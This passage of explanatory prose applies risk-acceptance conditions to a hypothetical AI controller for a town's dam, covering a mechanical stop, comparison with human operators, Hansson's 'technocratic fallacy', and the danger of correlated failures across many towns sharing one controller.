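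The vote meets the first condition, and the controller would replace the operators' risk instead of adding to it. The estimate is harder to establish. If the controller had already run forty similar dams for five years without an accident, the tenth-likelihood test used for natural extinction would rule out only risks above about 1% a year. The owner therefore relies on a mechanical stop that prevents the gates from opening too far, whatever the controller does. Engineers can test the stop and calculate how often it would fail.

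But the stop would also limit a human operator's mistakes. If adding it to the existing system cut the operators' risk to 1 in a million, the AI controller would be five times as dangerous as the best alternative, even though it was safer than the arrangement the town had accepted. The fourth condition would not be met unless keeping the operators was unreasonably expensive. Engineers can estimate that cost, but the residents should decide whether the saving is worth the extra risk. Hansson uses the term "technocratic fallacy" for the belief that people who can measure a risk are therefore entitled to decide whether others should bear it.

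If the stop worked only with the AI controller, the inference would hold for this town. Suppose, though, that 200 such towns use the same controller, and that a faulty update could disable the stops and open every dam on the same night. Each resident's yearly flood risk might still be 1 in 200,000, half what it was before. But a single mistake could now drown 20,000 people, a risk that no town voted on.
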